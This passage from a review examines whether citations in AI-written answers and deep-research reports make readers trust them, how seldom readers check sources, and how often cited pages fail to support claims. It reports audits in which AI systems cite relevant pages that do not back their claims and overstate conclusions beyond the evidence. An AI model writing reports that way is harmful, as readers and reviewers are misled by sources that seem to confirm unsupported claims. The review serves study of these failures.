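In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 online participants ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Each group saw zero, one or five citations per answer. Each citation was a small numeral that showed a web address when hovered over. Some participants got addresses from a web search for pages relevant to the answer, while others got random addresses from earlier participants' questions.

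The researchers searched for even the relevant pages after the answers were written, so those pages did not inform the answers. Citing them is a clear case of what Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization, and participants saw nothing on the screen to indicate this.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gain from adding citations was less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and the difference between one citation and five was not statistically significant.

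According to the paper's abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is thin. In the main regression, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. That puts random citations only about 0.13 points above no citations, a difference probably too small to distinguish from zero. The only direct comparison covers answers whose random citations participants had checked. Trust in these averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for uncited answers. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

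The drop of 0.27 is hard to explain. Random and relevant citations looked the same until someone hovered over them, and participants did so for only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers. To lower the average by 0.27, hovering would have had to lower the score of each of those answers by nearly three points, and the 7.55 for checked random citations is far too high for that. Much of the drop may therefore be chance variation between the 87 people who got random citations and the 110 who got relevant ones. If so, the abstract may be right after all, since a random citation looks as good as any other to someone who never hovers over it.

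In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. Each participant read answers that the researchers had collected from Google's AI-written search summaries for nine queries, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group of about 800 saw the answers without references, and another saw the same answers with clickable links. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one trust score.

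References raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. Both effects are very small, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Li and Aral also reshuffled the group assignments 500 times to see how often chance alone produced differences this large. The p-values were .03 and .04, so the effects are probably real.

Li and Aral then replaced one link in each of three answers with a broken or irrelevant one. The three were chosen at random from seven for each participant in the reference group. Trust in those answers was 0.02 points lower, which was not statistically significant. Participants spent the most time on the first answer they saw, but even there a bad link made no significant difference. Li and Aral left the other two queries out of this comparison because Google's own answers to them were already faulty. The answer about fighting inflation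 cited an article about how governments fight deflation.

This experiment comes closest of all these to a report in which most citations hold and one does not. However, participants rated the answer as a whole, and its text was the same whether or not the link worked, so a reader who noticed the bad link could reasonably have still trusted the answer.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models and found little sign that those that cite sources most often are also the most accurate, which weakens the case for preferring cited answers. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7 per cent of its answers, but ranked third for accuracy. GPT-5 ranked second for citing, at 97.8 per cent, and fifth for accuracy. The rank correlation between citing and accuracy was 0.31, but six models are too few to rule out a much stronger relationship, or none.

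### When a source can expose a wrong answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight questions with definite right and wrong answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants had help from a fictional AI system called Theta and weren't told that it was wrong half the time. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong.

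Theta's responses came with or without a paragraph of supporting detail, which the study calls an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's answer | Answer alone | With sources | With explanation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
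| Wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| Right | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% |

When answers had no explanation, adding sources lowered participants' agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and raised their agreement with right ones by six. AI-generated reports consist largely of supporting detail, so the last two columns, which cover answers with explanations, are a better guide to how people read such reports. With explanations, adding sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by about six points, and participants still accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong answers.

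Participants accepted 69.7 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. For example, one of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve wrong answers had contradictory explanations, so some of the difference may come from the particular questions.

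*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar benefit for chatbots that analyse data. Citing the steps of the analysis made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate.

### Why the results differ

Ding and colleagues, like Li and Aral, varied the quality of the citations but not of the answers. Kim and colleagues instead attached good sources to both right and wrong answers. The two sets of results are compatible because a bad link gives readers little reason to reject a sound answer, while a good link gives them the means to reject a wrong one.

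The experiments also measured different things. A trust rating records an impression, while Kim and colleagues made people commit to an answer. They also collected ratings, which resemble the results of the other two experiments much more closely. When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding sources raised participants' average rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, even though fewer people accepted the answer. Participants' confidence in their own final answers also rose, from 4.92 to 5.43. When the wrong answer already had an explanation, sources barely changed the justification rating (5.51 without them and 5.44 with them).

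When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked at least one source answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent of the time for those who had sources but didn't click and 19.5 per cent for those who had none. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may arise because more careful or more suspicious people were more likely to do so. Forty-five participants wrote that they had not followed Theta's answer because it conflicted with the sources.

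But 37.0 per cent is still a low score on questions with two possible answers. In nearly two-thirds of these cases, participants opened a real, relevant source and still answered incorrectly. They may have opened only one of the three pages, or skimmed it without finding the relevant passage. The study doesn't establish which, but it does show that readers can open a source without successfully checking the claim.

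In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, checking a citation meant only hovering over a numeral to see a web address. An address can look out of place, but it seldom reveals whether an answer is wrong. Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues had expected this, on the theory that people monitor what they don't trust. If distrust leads to checking, the lower ratings are not evidence that checking exposed anything. Finding a random address also didn't significantly lower participants' trust in the answers that followed.

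In the paragraph about Port Ellery, the sentence that shops lost no trade is like one of Theta's wrong answers, because the survey behind note 2 contradicts it. An officer who opens the survey has a fair chance of seeing the problem. No source contradicts the ridership sentence, however. The officer would have to read the city's whole evaluation to establish that it has no ridership figure, and may well stop after finding the 12 per cent. None of these experiments tested how readers respond to a source that neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

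### How often readers open a source

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) observed how 12 undergraduates used references in nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The researchers asked the students to study the answers and judge their accuracy, but didn't mention references. Rates of hovering over and clicking references stayed below 25 per cent on every system, yet average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

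Satisfaction was high even for systems with poor references, such as Qwen, whose references the researchers had scored at 2.27 out of 4 for accuracy, compared with 3.25 for ChatGPT's. But someone may be pleased with a clear answer and still doubt it. With only 12 students, the differences between systems mean little. The low overall rate of checking is more informative, because these students were told to judge accuracy and still didn't check most references.

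The table sets this result beside the others.

| Study | What counted as checking | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering to see a web address | 9.8% of cited answers |
| Kim and colleagues, experiment | Clicking at least one of three links | 25.8% of answers with sources |
| Kim and colleagues, think-aloud study | Clicking a source while describing one's thoughts to a researcher | 63.8% |
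| Ouyang and Narechania | Hovering over or clicking a reference | About 22% and 12% on ChatGPT, the highest of nine systems |

The think-aloud study stands out, but it had only 16 participants, who explained what they were doing as they worked through their questions with ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues caution that this set-up can change how people behave. Participants would plausibly be more diligent with a researcher listening. The online experiments are probably closer to ordinary reading, although their participants also knew they were in a study and had no stake in the answers.

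Li and Aral counted every click on the page, including those needed to submit ratings, so they did not directly measure how often readers opened sources. Participants who saw links made, on average, about a third of a click more per page than those who didn't, and spent about six seconds longer on each page. If all the extra clicks opened sources, readers opened roughly one source for every three answers.

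A minority of readers do most of the checking. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a source, while 45 clicked one in all four tasks that offered sources. In Ding and colleagues' study, 83 of the 197 people who saw citations hovered over at least one. Most people in both studies checked nothing, so an average of 25 per cent doesn't mean that a typical reader checks every fourth answer. A report with only one reader may not get checked at all.

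Participants in Kim and colleagues' study did not click on sources more often when an answer was wrong. Without an explanation, they clicked on sources for 27.9 per cent of wrong answers and 28.2 per cent of right ones. With an explanation, the figures were 22.1 and 25.0 per cent. Clicking on the sources for a wrong answer could help participants, but nothing about the wrong answers seems to have led them to click. Readers of a report will probably give an unsupported sentence no more scrutiny than the sentences around it, unless something else raises a doubt.

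These rates apply to answers with a few links, and a report may have dozens. Kim and colleagues counted an answer as checked if the participant clicked any one of three sources, so the rate for any single source was probably lower. More citations do give readers more chances to check at least one. When each answer had five citations, 59 of 101 people hovered over a citation at least once, compared with 24 of 96 when each answer had one. It is less clear whether readers check less as they go through a long document. Ding and colleagues found no significant decline in checking over ten questions. In Li and Aral's study, answers with links got more clicks and time than those without, but the difference shrank after the first few answers.

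### Borrowed authority outside AI

People also see false claims attributed to respectable sources in messages from friends and in the news. In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) tested such messages on 2,580 WhatsApp users in the United Kingdom. Each user saw a realistic mock-up of one message about climate change or voter identification. The message was either true or false, and either had the BBC News logo and a link to the BBC website or named no source. In the false climate message, the Sun's natural cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century, compared with 0.1 to 0.2°C in the true version.

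Participants rated the message's accuracy from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true).

| Message | BBC News | No source |
|---|---|---|
| True | 2.01 | 1.84 |
| False | 1.89 | 1.65 |

The BBC label raised credibility by about 0.2 points overall, slightly more than the 0.16-point gap between true and false messages. A false message with the label was about as credible as a true message without it. Vaccari and colleagues go further and describe responses to false BBC messages as statistically indistinguishable from responses to true ones. But true messages scored significantly higher overall, and there was no evidence that the gap depended on the label, so the results don't show that the label made people unable to tell true from false. The effects are small. The label explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in credibility, and all four averages are close to 2, which stood for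 "not sure".

The label also made people less inclined to ask the sender for more information (1.55 versus 1.78 on a 0-to-4 scale). It had no significant effect on whether they intended to look up the claim themselves. For an overseer, the drop in questions may matter more than the small rise in belief, because an unsupported claim is more likely to go uncorrected if nobody asks about it.

Because the message itself named the BBC, the experiment bears more closely on wrong citations than on uncited claims such as the ridership figure.

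Citing a respectable source does not always make a claim seem truer. In *De invloed van verwijzing naar wetenschappelijke autoriteit op de waarheidsperceptie*, a Dutch study of how references to scientific authority affect perceived truth, Reijnierse and van der Meulen (2022) showed 147 people ten plausible but inaccurate science-news items. The items cited no source, a professor, a university or a combination, depending on the participant's group. Participants found the items truer when they cited a university or the combination than when they cited only a professor. Reijnierse and van der Meulen conclude that non-specialists do not necessarily rely on authority when judging whether something is true. However, each group had fewer than 40 people, so the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Vaccari and colleagues found.

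Something placed beside a claim can make it more believable without appearing to be evidence. Psychologists call this truthiness. In *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015) showed people difficult trivia claims, such as that macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches. Some claims had a related photo that didn't help with the answer, such as one of macadamia nuts. Others had an unrelated photo, such as one of a rubbish bin, or no photo.

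In the first experiment, with 208 participants, related photos made people a fifth of a standard deviation more inclined to answer "true" than no photo did. Unrelated photos made no difference. One explanation is that a related photo makes the claim easier to picture, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Another is that they search the photo for details that seem to support the claim. A footnote to the city's evaluation might affect a reader who never opens it in either way, since an official study of the bus lane is easy to imagine and seems a likely source for a ridership figure. This is speculation, because a footnote, unlike a photo, implies that its source supports the claim.

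The effect appeared when the same person saw some claims with photos and some without, but disappeared when each person saw only one kind. Newman and colleagues suggest that people judge how easily they take in a claim by comparing it with the others around it. In experiments by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral, citations raised trust even though each participant saw only cited or only uncited answers, so their effect evidently doesn't depend on this contrast. But contrast could still matter in a report, where cited and uncited sentences appear side by side.

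### An uncited claim beside a cited one

In all the chatbot experiments with trust ratings, participants rated whole answers. If someone gives a paragraph 8 out of 10 instead of 7.7 because it has notes, the rating doesn't show which sentences they trusted more. They might have placed more trust only in the claims with notes, or in every claim in the paragraph. Only the second possibility would help explain why readers accept the ridership figure, and even then a reader might believe the figure without attributing it to the city. To measure misattribution, researchers would have to ask readers where the claim came from, which they did not do in these experiments.

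The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates scepticism (recognizing that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies in its table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Researchers therefore often know that people accepted a wrong answer, but not whether they missed the problem, suspected it but didn't check, or checked and failed to find it. Missing the problem seems the most likely failure with the ridership sentence, because an officer who assumes that note 1 covers the sentence has no reason to be suspicious.

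None of the 18 studies, as Blanchard and colleagues describe them, tested whether readers attribute an uncited claim to the source cited for a claim beside it. A brief search found no other experiment that did.

The existing results don't settle what such an experiment would find. The truthiness research suggests that an uncited sentence might look weaker next to cited ones. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants said something similar, and one called an answer without links a "red flag". But participants as a whole accepted more wrong answers when there were no sources. A whole answer without links is also much easier to notice than one sentence without a note. In a paragraph, readers can attribute the missing note to the usual citation conventions, and source guessing would lead them towards crediting the claim to the city's evaluation.

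A direct test could show one group of readers the Port Ellery paragraph with its notes and another group the same paragraph without them, then ask both how likely it is that ridership rose by a third and who reported the figure. If readers extend their trust in the notes to the ridership sentence, the first group should believe it more and name the city more often. If the sentence instead stands out because it lacks a note when those around it have them, the first group should believe it less. The effects of citations measured so far have rarely exceeded a fifth of a standard deviation, and detecting a difference of that size with 80 per cent probability takes about 400 readers in each group.

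## How often the cited page fails to support the claim

Researchers chose which answers or links would be faulty in the reader experiments, but several teams have counted the faults that real systems introduce by comparing reports with their sources. Their estimates range from about one claim in ten to almost every claim. Much of that range exists because the teams counted different things.

### Citation precision and citation recall

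Citation recall is the share of statements in a text that their own citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. A system that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. If it instead cited one sentence correctly and left the others uncited, its precision would be perfect but its recall would be poor.

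The bus-lane paragraph has four sentences and three notes. Only the trip-time sentence has a note that supports it, so recall is one in four and precision is one in three. The ridership sentence has no note, so it lowers recall but doesn't affect precision. An audit that reports only precision will therefore miss uncited claims.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined both measures and used them to audit four early AI search engines. They put 1,450 queries to each, including past Google searches, Reddit questions and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Trained annotators read the cited pages and applied the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues to each sentence of the engines' answers.

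Some citations support only part of a sentence. Suppose a sentence states that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, with a separate source for each benefit. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so Liu and colleagues count both as good citations. If *F* is the number of citations that fully support their sentence, *J* the number that do so only jointly, and *N* the number of all citations, then

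precision = (*F* + *J*) / *N*

| System, early 2023 | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% |

YouChat, which often gave no citation at all, pulls the average recall down. The other three average 65 per cent.

Annotators also rated how helpful each answer seemed. Bing Chat had the best citation precision and the lowest rating, and YouChat had the worst precision and the highest rating. The correlation between precision and rating was −0.96, though across only four systems. Liu and colleagues suggest that Bing Chat stayed closer to the wording of its sources, even when they were irrelevant. When asked what drives the evolution of society, for example, it gave well-cited passages on biological evolution. Readers who judge citations by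 how helpful the answer seems could easily misjudge them.

### Sound citations in a poorly supported report

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of audit to deep research agents. In August 2025, the team put 303 questions to nine search engines and agents and split the answers into statements. For each answer, they built two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites. The other marks which sources an AI judge found to support the statement, whether or not it cites them.

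Citation accuracy, their name for precision, is the share of marks in the first grid that also appear in the second. Their other main measure is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports. This measure is more lenient than recall because an uncited statement passes if any listed source supports it.

| Deep research agent | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without support |
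|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 53.6% |

YouChat's results are the most worrying for a reviewer who checks only a few notes. Most of the cited pages would support the claims, so the reviewer might reasonably conclude that the report was sound, even though three-quarters of its relevant statements had no support.

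But these figures don't fit together well. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements, seven of them relevant, and six citations, three or four of them accurate. If 97.5 per cent of the relevant statements had no support, nearly all the accurate citations must have been on statements the audit set aside as irrelevant, such as opening and closing remarks. Averaging across reports may explain some of this, but probably not all. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3 per cent in one place and 40.3 in another, and the judge's verdicts on support correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62 on 100 checks). The two measures can clearly diverge, but the scores for individual systems are less certain.

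### Working links to relevant pages

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, separated three ways in which a citation can fail. They gave 14 models the same web-search tools and drew 130 research queries from two existing benchmarks. A parser, which is a program that follows fixed rules, then paired each sentence in the reports with its citations. Each pair went through three yes-or-no tests:

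- *Link Works*: does the page open?
- *Relevant Content*: does the page cover the same topic as the claim, according to an AI judge?
- *Fact Check*: does the page support the claim's facts, numbers and dates, according to an AI judge?

| Model | Link works | Page relevant | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
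| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
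| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 models that Onweller and colleagues call frontier models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims. The other three, the open models Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B, produced a properly cited report for only 17 to 40 per cent of queries.

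Most unsupported claims cited a page on the right subject. GPT-5.4 cited a relevant page for 93.7 per cent of its claims, but the cited pages supported 47.7 per cent of all claims. So at least 46 per cent of its claims, or 88 per cent of its unsupported ones, cited a relevant page that did not support them. By the same calculation, at least 62 per cent of every frontier model's unsupported claims cited a relevant page.

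Readers are most easily misled when a working link leads to a relevant page that doesn't support the claim. A dead link or a page about parking fines would give them a reason to doubt the claim, but here they have to read closely enough to notice that the fact is missing or contradicted. The council officer who opens note 2 will see a genuine survey of Port Ellery's shopkeepers. Until the officer reaches the results, it will seem to confirm that shops lost no trade. Many of Kim and colleagues' participants opened a source of this kind and still accepted a wrong answer. A relevant source is also easy to guess later, once the reader has forgotten where the claim came from.

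### Which source an uncited sentence belongs to

Before testing a sentence, Onweller and colleagues had to decide which citation covered it. Their parser applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, because AI systems often use one reference for several related claims.

In the bus-lane paragraph, note 1 covers the trip-time sentence. The ridership sentence has no note, so the parser pairs it with the next note, note 2, which cites the survey of shopkeepers. This gives four pairs of claim and source, and one passes. If only sentences with their own notes counted, one of three pairs would pass. Liu and colleagues assigned each citation only to the sentence containing it, so the ridership sentence fails their recall test because it has no citation, rather than a wrong one.

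The rule can also produce false failures. Suppose the city's evaluation did report a rise in ridership, and the agent had followed the American Psychological Association's advice to cite a source once and continue. The parser would test the ridership figure against the shopkeepers' survey and reject it. The rule also misses unsupported sentences after the last citation in a passage, because there is no later citation to test them against. Nobody has measured how much the scores would change under a different rule.

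### More searching and less support

Onweller and colleagues also limited how many searches, page fetches and other tool calls two models could make before writing. The table shows the share of claims that passed *Fact Check*.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
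| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

From the lowest limit to the highest, the rate at which cited pages supported the claims fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper's "42%" is the average of these two falls. At every limit, more than 92 per cent of links worked and more than 92 per cent of pages were relevant, so readers would have seen no outward sign of the decline.

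Claude's score fell fairly steadily, but GPT-5.4's fell sharply before 10 calls and after 100, and by only about nine points in between. Onweller and colleagues don't give the number of claims behind each percentage, and a report written after two tool calls may contain very few. They attribute the decline to information overload, but more searching may also lead to longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The experiment didn't hold the content of the reports constant, so it can't separate the two explanations. Under either one, a long list of relevant sources isn't evidence that the agent used them accurately.

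### How far to trust the 39 to 77 per cent

Several features of the audit probably exaggerate the failures. *Fact Check* gives a zero if the page contradicts the claim, if the fact is absent or if the judge is uncertain, so we can't tell how many of GPT-5.4's failures were false claims, how many were missing from the page and how many were unclear. The grading prompt in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, has separate labels for contradiction, partial support and insufficient material, and specifies that failing to obtain a page is not contradiction.

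Page length could matter even more. The relevance judge received only 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps 800 words. Onweller and colleagues mention this limit only for the relevance test, but if it also applied to *Fact Check*, a figure on page 30 of the city's evaluation would count as absent.

Whole sentences are also harder to support than single facts. In an example from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), an agent wrote that the accounting firm PwC was investing $1 billion in AI, and that this was roughly 0.5 per cent of its annual fee income. The cited press release supports the investment but not the percentage, so a yes-or-no test of the sentence would count both as unsupported. By contrast, *Fact Check* passes claims that are "consistent" with the page, which could include some that the page doesn't support.

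Each model may have answered fewer than 130 queries, perhaps 30 or a multiple of 30. The paper reports the percentage of each model's queries that produced valid citations. Values such as 16.7, 83.3 and 96.7 per cent are impossible with 130 queries, but all the published values are possible with 30. If each model answered 30, Pixtral Large's scores come from five reports.

The verdicts also depend on an AI judge, which the team calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, and companies have since replaced many of the models tested. The exact percentages are therefore a weak guide to current reports. The gap between how often cited pages are relevant and how often they support the claim is more reliable because it appears in every model tested, although shortening the pages could account for part of it.

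### Conclusions stronger than their sources

A report can cite a supporting source for each finding and still draw a conclusion that the findings don't justify. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. A smoothed claim draws on several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but the claim as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

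To measure smoothing, they had an AI model extract each report's main conclusions, typically four to eight. One AI agent then searched all the documents cited in the report for evidence supporting each conclusion, while a "skeptic" agent searched them for exceptions, limits and contrary results. This evidence was then grouped by topic, and GPT-5 scored each conclusion by how much rewriting it needed.

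| Score | Smallest change that would make the claim faithful |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change something material, such as the scope or certainty |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present it as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

"Local shops lost no trade" would probably score 4 if it were a main conclusion, because the survey's results are mixed. One real conclusion that scored 5 was that a method for training AI models across institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences in their data. According to the cited documents, the method can reduce the problem, but performance still gets worse as the differences grow.

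Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on questions from four benchmarks, with 95 to 445 conclusions for each combination of system and benchmark. They treat a score of 3 or more as material smoothing and 4 or more as severe. The ranges below run from each system's best benchmark to its worst.

| System | Material smoothing | Severe smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.7–31.6% | 1.9–4.2% |
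| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8–27.4% | 1.2–2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.7–54.0% | 2.7–8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.1–59.5% | 5.4–9.1% |
| QUEST | 55.2–73.0% | 11.6–23.0% |
| DR Tulu | 58.8–68.5% | 7.1–13.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85.0–93.4% | 22.5–35.4% |

Even in the best result, more than a fifth of conclusions are materially overstated, and the worst rate is about four times as high. A reviewer used to one system could therefore badly misjudge another. Severe smoothing is much rarer, so most of these conclusions point in roughly the right direction but omit a condition that would change how a reader applied them.

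The rates depend on the judge's threshold. When two people scored 73 of the conclusions, one agreed with only 62 per cent of the judge's scores of 3 or more. Two other AI judges gave higher scores overall but ranked the three systems in that sample in the same order, which suggests the comparison between systems is more reliable than the percentages.

The study also gives some reason to doubt that more sources always make reports worse. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but within a single system the correlation between the number of documents and smoothing was almost zero (0.03). This doesn't refute the search-depth result, which is about tool calls and failed fact checks rather than cited documents and smoothing. But it suggests that other differences between systems matter more than the number of sources, perhaps including how much of each cited page the agent reads.

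A reviewer who checks notes one at a time can easily miss that a report has smoothed over a qualification. The cited page may support the sentence, while the qualification is in another document cited three pages earlier.

### Health conclusions and Cochrane reviews

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) compared AI conclusions with those of experts, using questions from 268 Cochrane reviews, which assess and combine the available studies on a medical question. The study tested eight models and agents as well as three consumer services, including Google's AI Overview. An AI pipeline split each conclusion into single facts and labelled each one as supported by the Cochrane review, contradicted by it, or neither.

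Depending on the system and its access to the web, 94 to 100 per cent of the conclusions contained at least one fact that the review did not support. This sounds worse than it is, because long conclusions offer many chances to fail. Those from OpenAI's o3-deep-research averaged 34 facts when the agent had unrestricted access to the web. If each fact had only a 10 per cent chance of lacking support, independently of the others, the share of conclusions with at least one such fact would be

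1 − 0.9³⁴ ≈ 0.97

For o3-deep-research, the reviews supported 60.9 per cent of individual facts, neither supported nor contradicted 35.5 per cent, and contradicted 3.6 per cent. Even so, 55 per cent of its conclusions contained at least one contradiction.

These rates come from comparing claims with the Cochrane review, not with the pages the system cited, so they are not rates of wrong citation. A fact cited accurately from a trial would count as unsupported if the review never mentioned it. An accurately cited claim can also count as a contradiction. For example, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials and meta-analyses had found no significant benefit from early surgery for a type of brain haemorrhage, but the Cochrane review concluded that surgery may improve recovery and reduce deaths. The system's statement could be a fair account of the studies it named and still conflict with a review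 of all the evidence, and a reader who checked only those studies would not discover the conflict.

Newer models do better on this task but have not solved it. In a September 2026 update on 185 more recent reviews, with access to the Cochrane reviews blocked, GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest factual precision score, 0.44. This score is the share of facts that are supported multiplied by the share that the review does not contradict.

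### Why the rates differ

These methods would give different results even on the same text. The table applies four of them to the bus-lane paragraph, assuming the link to the invented follow-up study does not open.

| Measure | Share that passes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall, Liu and colleagues | 1 of 4 sentences | The ridership sentence fails because it has no note |
| *Fact Check*, Onweller and colleagues | 1 of 4 pairs | The parser tests the ridership sentence against note 2 |
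| Citation precision, Liu and colleagues | 1 of 3 citations | The ridership sentence does not count |
| Citation accuracy, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 1 of 2 citations | Sources that cannot be opened do not count either |

The lowest failure rate comes from an audit by Xu and others, reported in the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026). They found insufficient support for about 11 per cent of 98,020 "atomic" claims, each containing a single fact. The difference from Onweller and colleagues' result may come partly from the size of the unit checked. If each sentence contained three facts and the facts failed independently, an 11 per cent failure rate for facts would produce a failure rate of about 30 per cent for sentences (1 − 0.89³).

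Recall also varied with the type of question in the 2023 audit, averaging 63.4 per cent for Google queries with a short factual answer and 44.3 per cent for the Oxford essay questions. Most deep research reports address questions closer to the essay questions, since people commission them when no single page has the answer.

### Errors in reports and errors by readers

All these rates describe what AI systems write. None of the audits tested whether ordinary readers would accept the faulty citations.

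Each unsupported claim might be more convincing in a report that contains fewer of them, if readers respond to rare unsupported claims as Bell and colleagues' participants did to rare advertisements.

The audits also don't show how often an uncited, unsupported claim appears beside a properly cited one, as in the ridership sentence. Recall counts such claims together with wrongly cited ones, precision leaves them out, and the parser assigns them a citation that the system never gave. Such claims could be counted from Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' two grids by finding each row with no marks in either grid next to a row where the same source is marked in both. The team's eight published measures don't include that count.

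## Where in the writing process claims are attached to the wrong source

An audit of a finished report can show that note 2 doesn't support "local shops lost no trade", but not how the note came to be attached to that claim. The agent may have misread the survey, merged it with another page, lost a note between drafts, or written the sentence first and looked for a source afterwards. To test these possibilities, some researchers have read the records that agents leave as they work, and others have changed what a model reads and checked whether its citations change too.

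### From plan to cited report

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* examined Nvidia AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open-source systems on a test called DeepResearch Bench. Each system divides the work among several components, and a claim typically passes through four steps:

1. A planning step turns the question into an outline or a list of subtasks.
2. A search tool finds web pages, and a "searcher" cuts snippets from them or summarizes them.
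3. A "researcher" combines the snippets and summaries into notes with citations.
4. An "orchestrator", which directs the other components, assembles the notes into the final report. In MS-Agent, a "reporter" drafts the chapters first and the orchestrator edits them.

The trip-time figure from Port Ellery could therefore be rewritten two or three times before it reached the council officer. The component that writes the final sentence may work only from another component's notes on the city's evaluation. At every step, the system can lose or change the finding or its web address.

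### Error rates at each step

The researchers ran the systems on 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences per component for each question. They compared every sentence with the material that the component had received, not with the original web pages. A component that accurately repeated someone else's mistake therefore passed. An AI judge sorted the failures into four types:

- *Hallucination*: the component's inputs do not fully support the sentence.
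- *Uncited input reliance*: the inputs support the sentence, but only with the help of a passage that has no citation.
- *Uncited output*: the inputs had citations, but the sentence has none.
- *Insufficient citations*: the sentence has citations, but they leave out a source that it needs.

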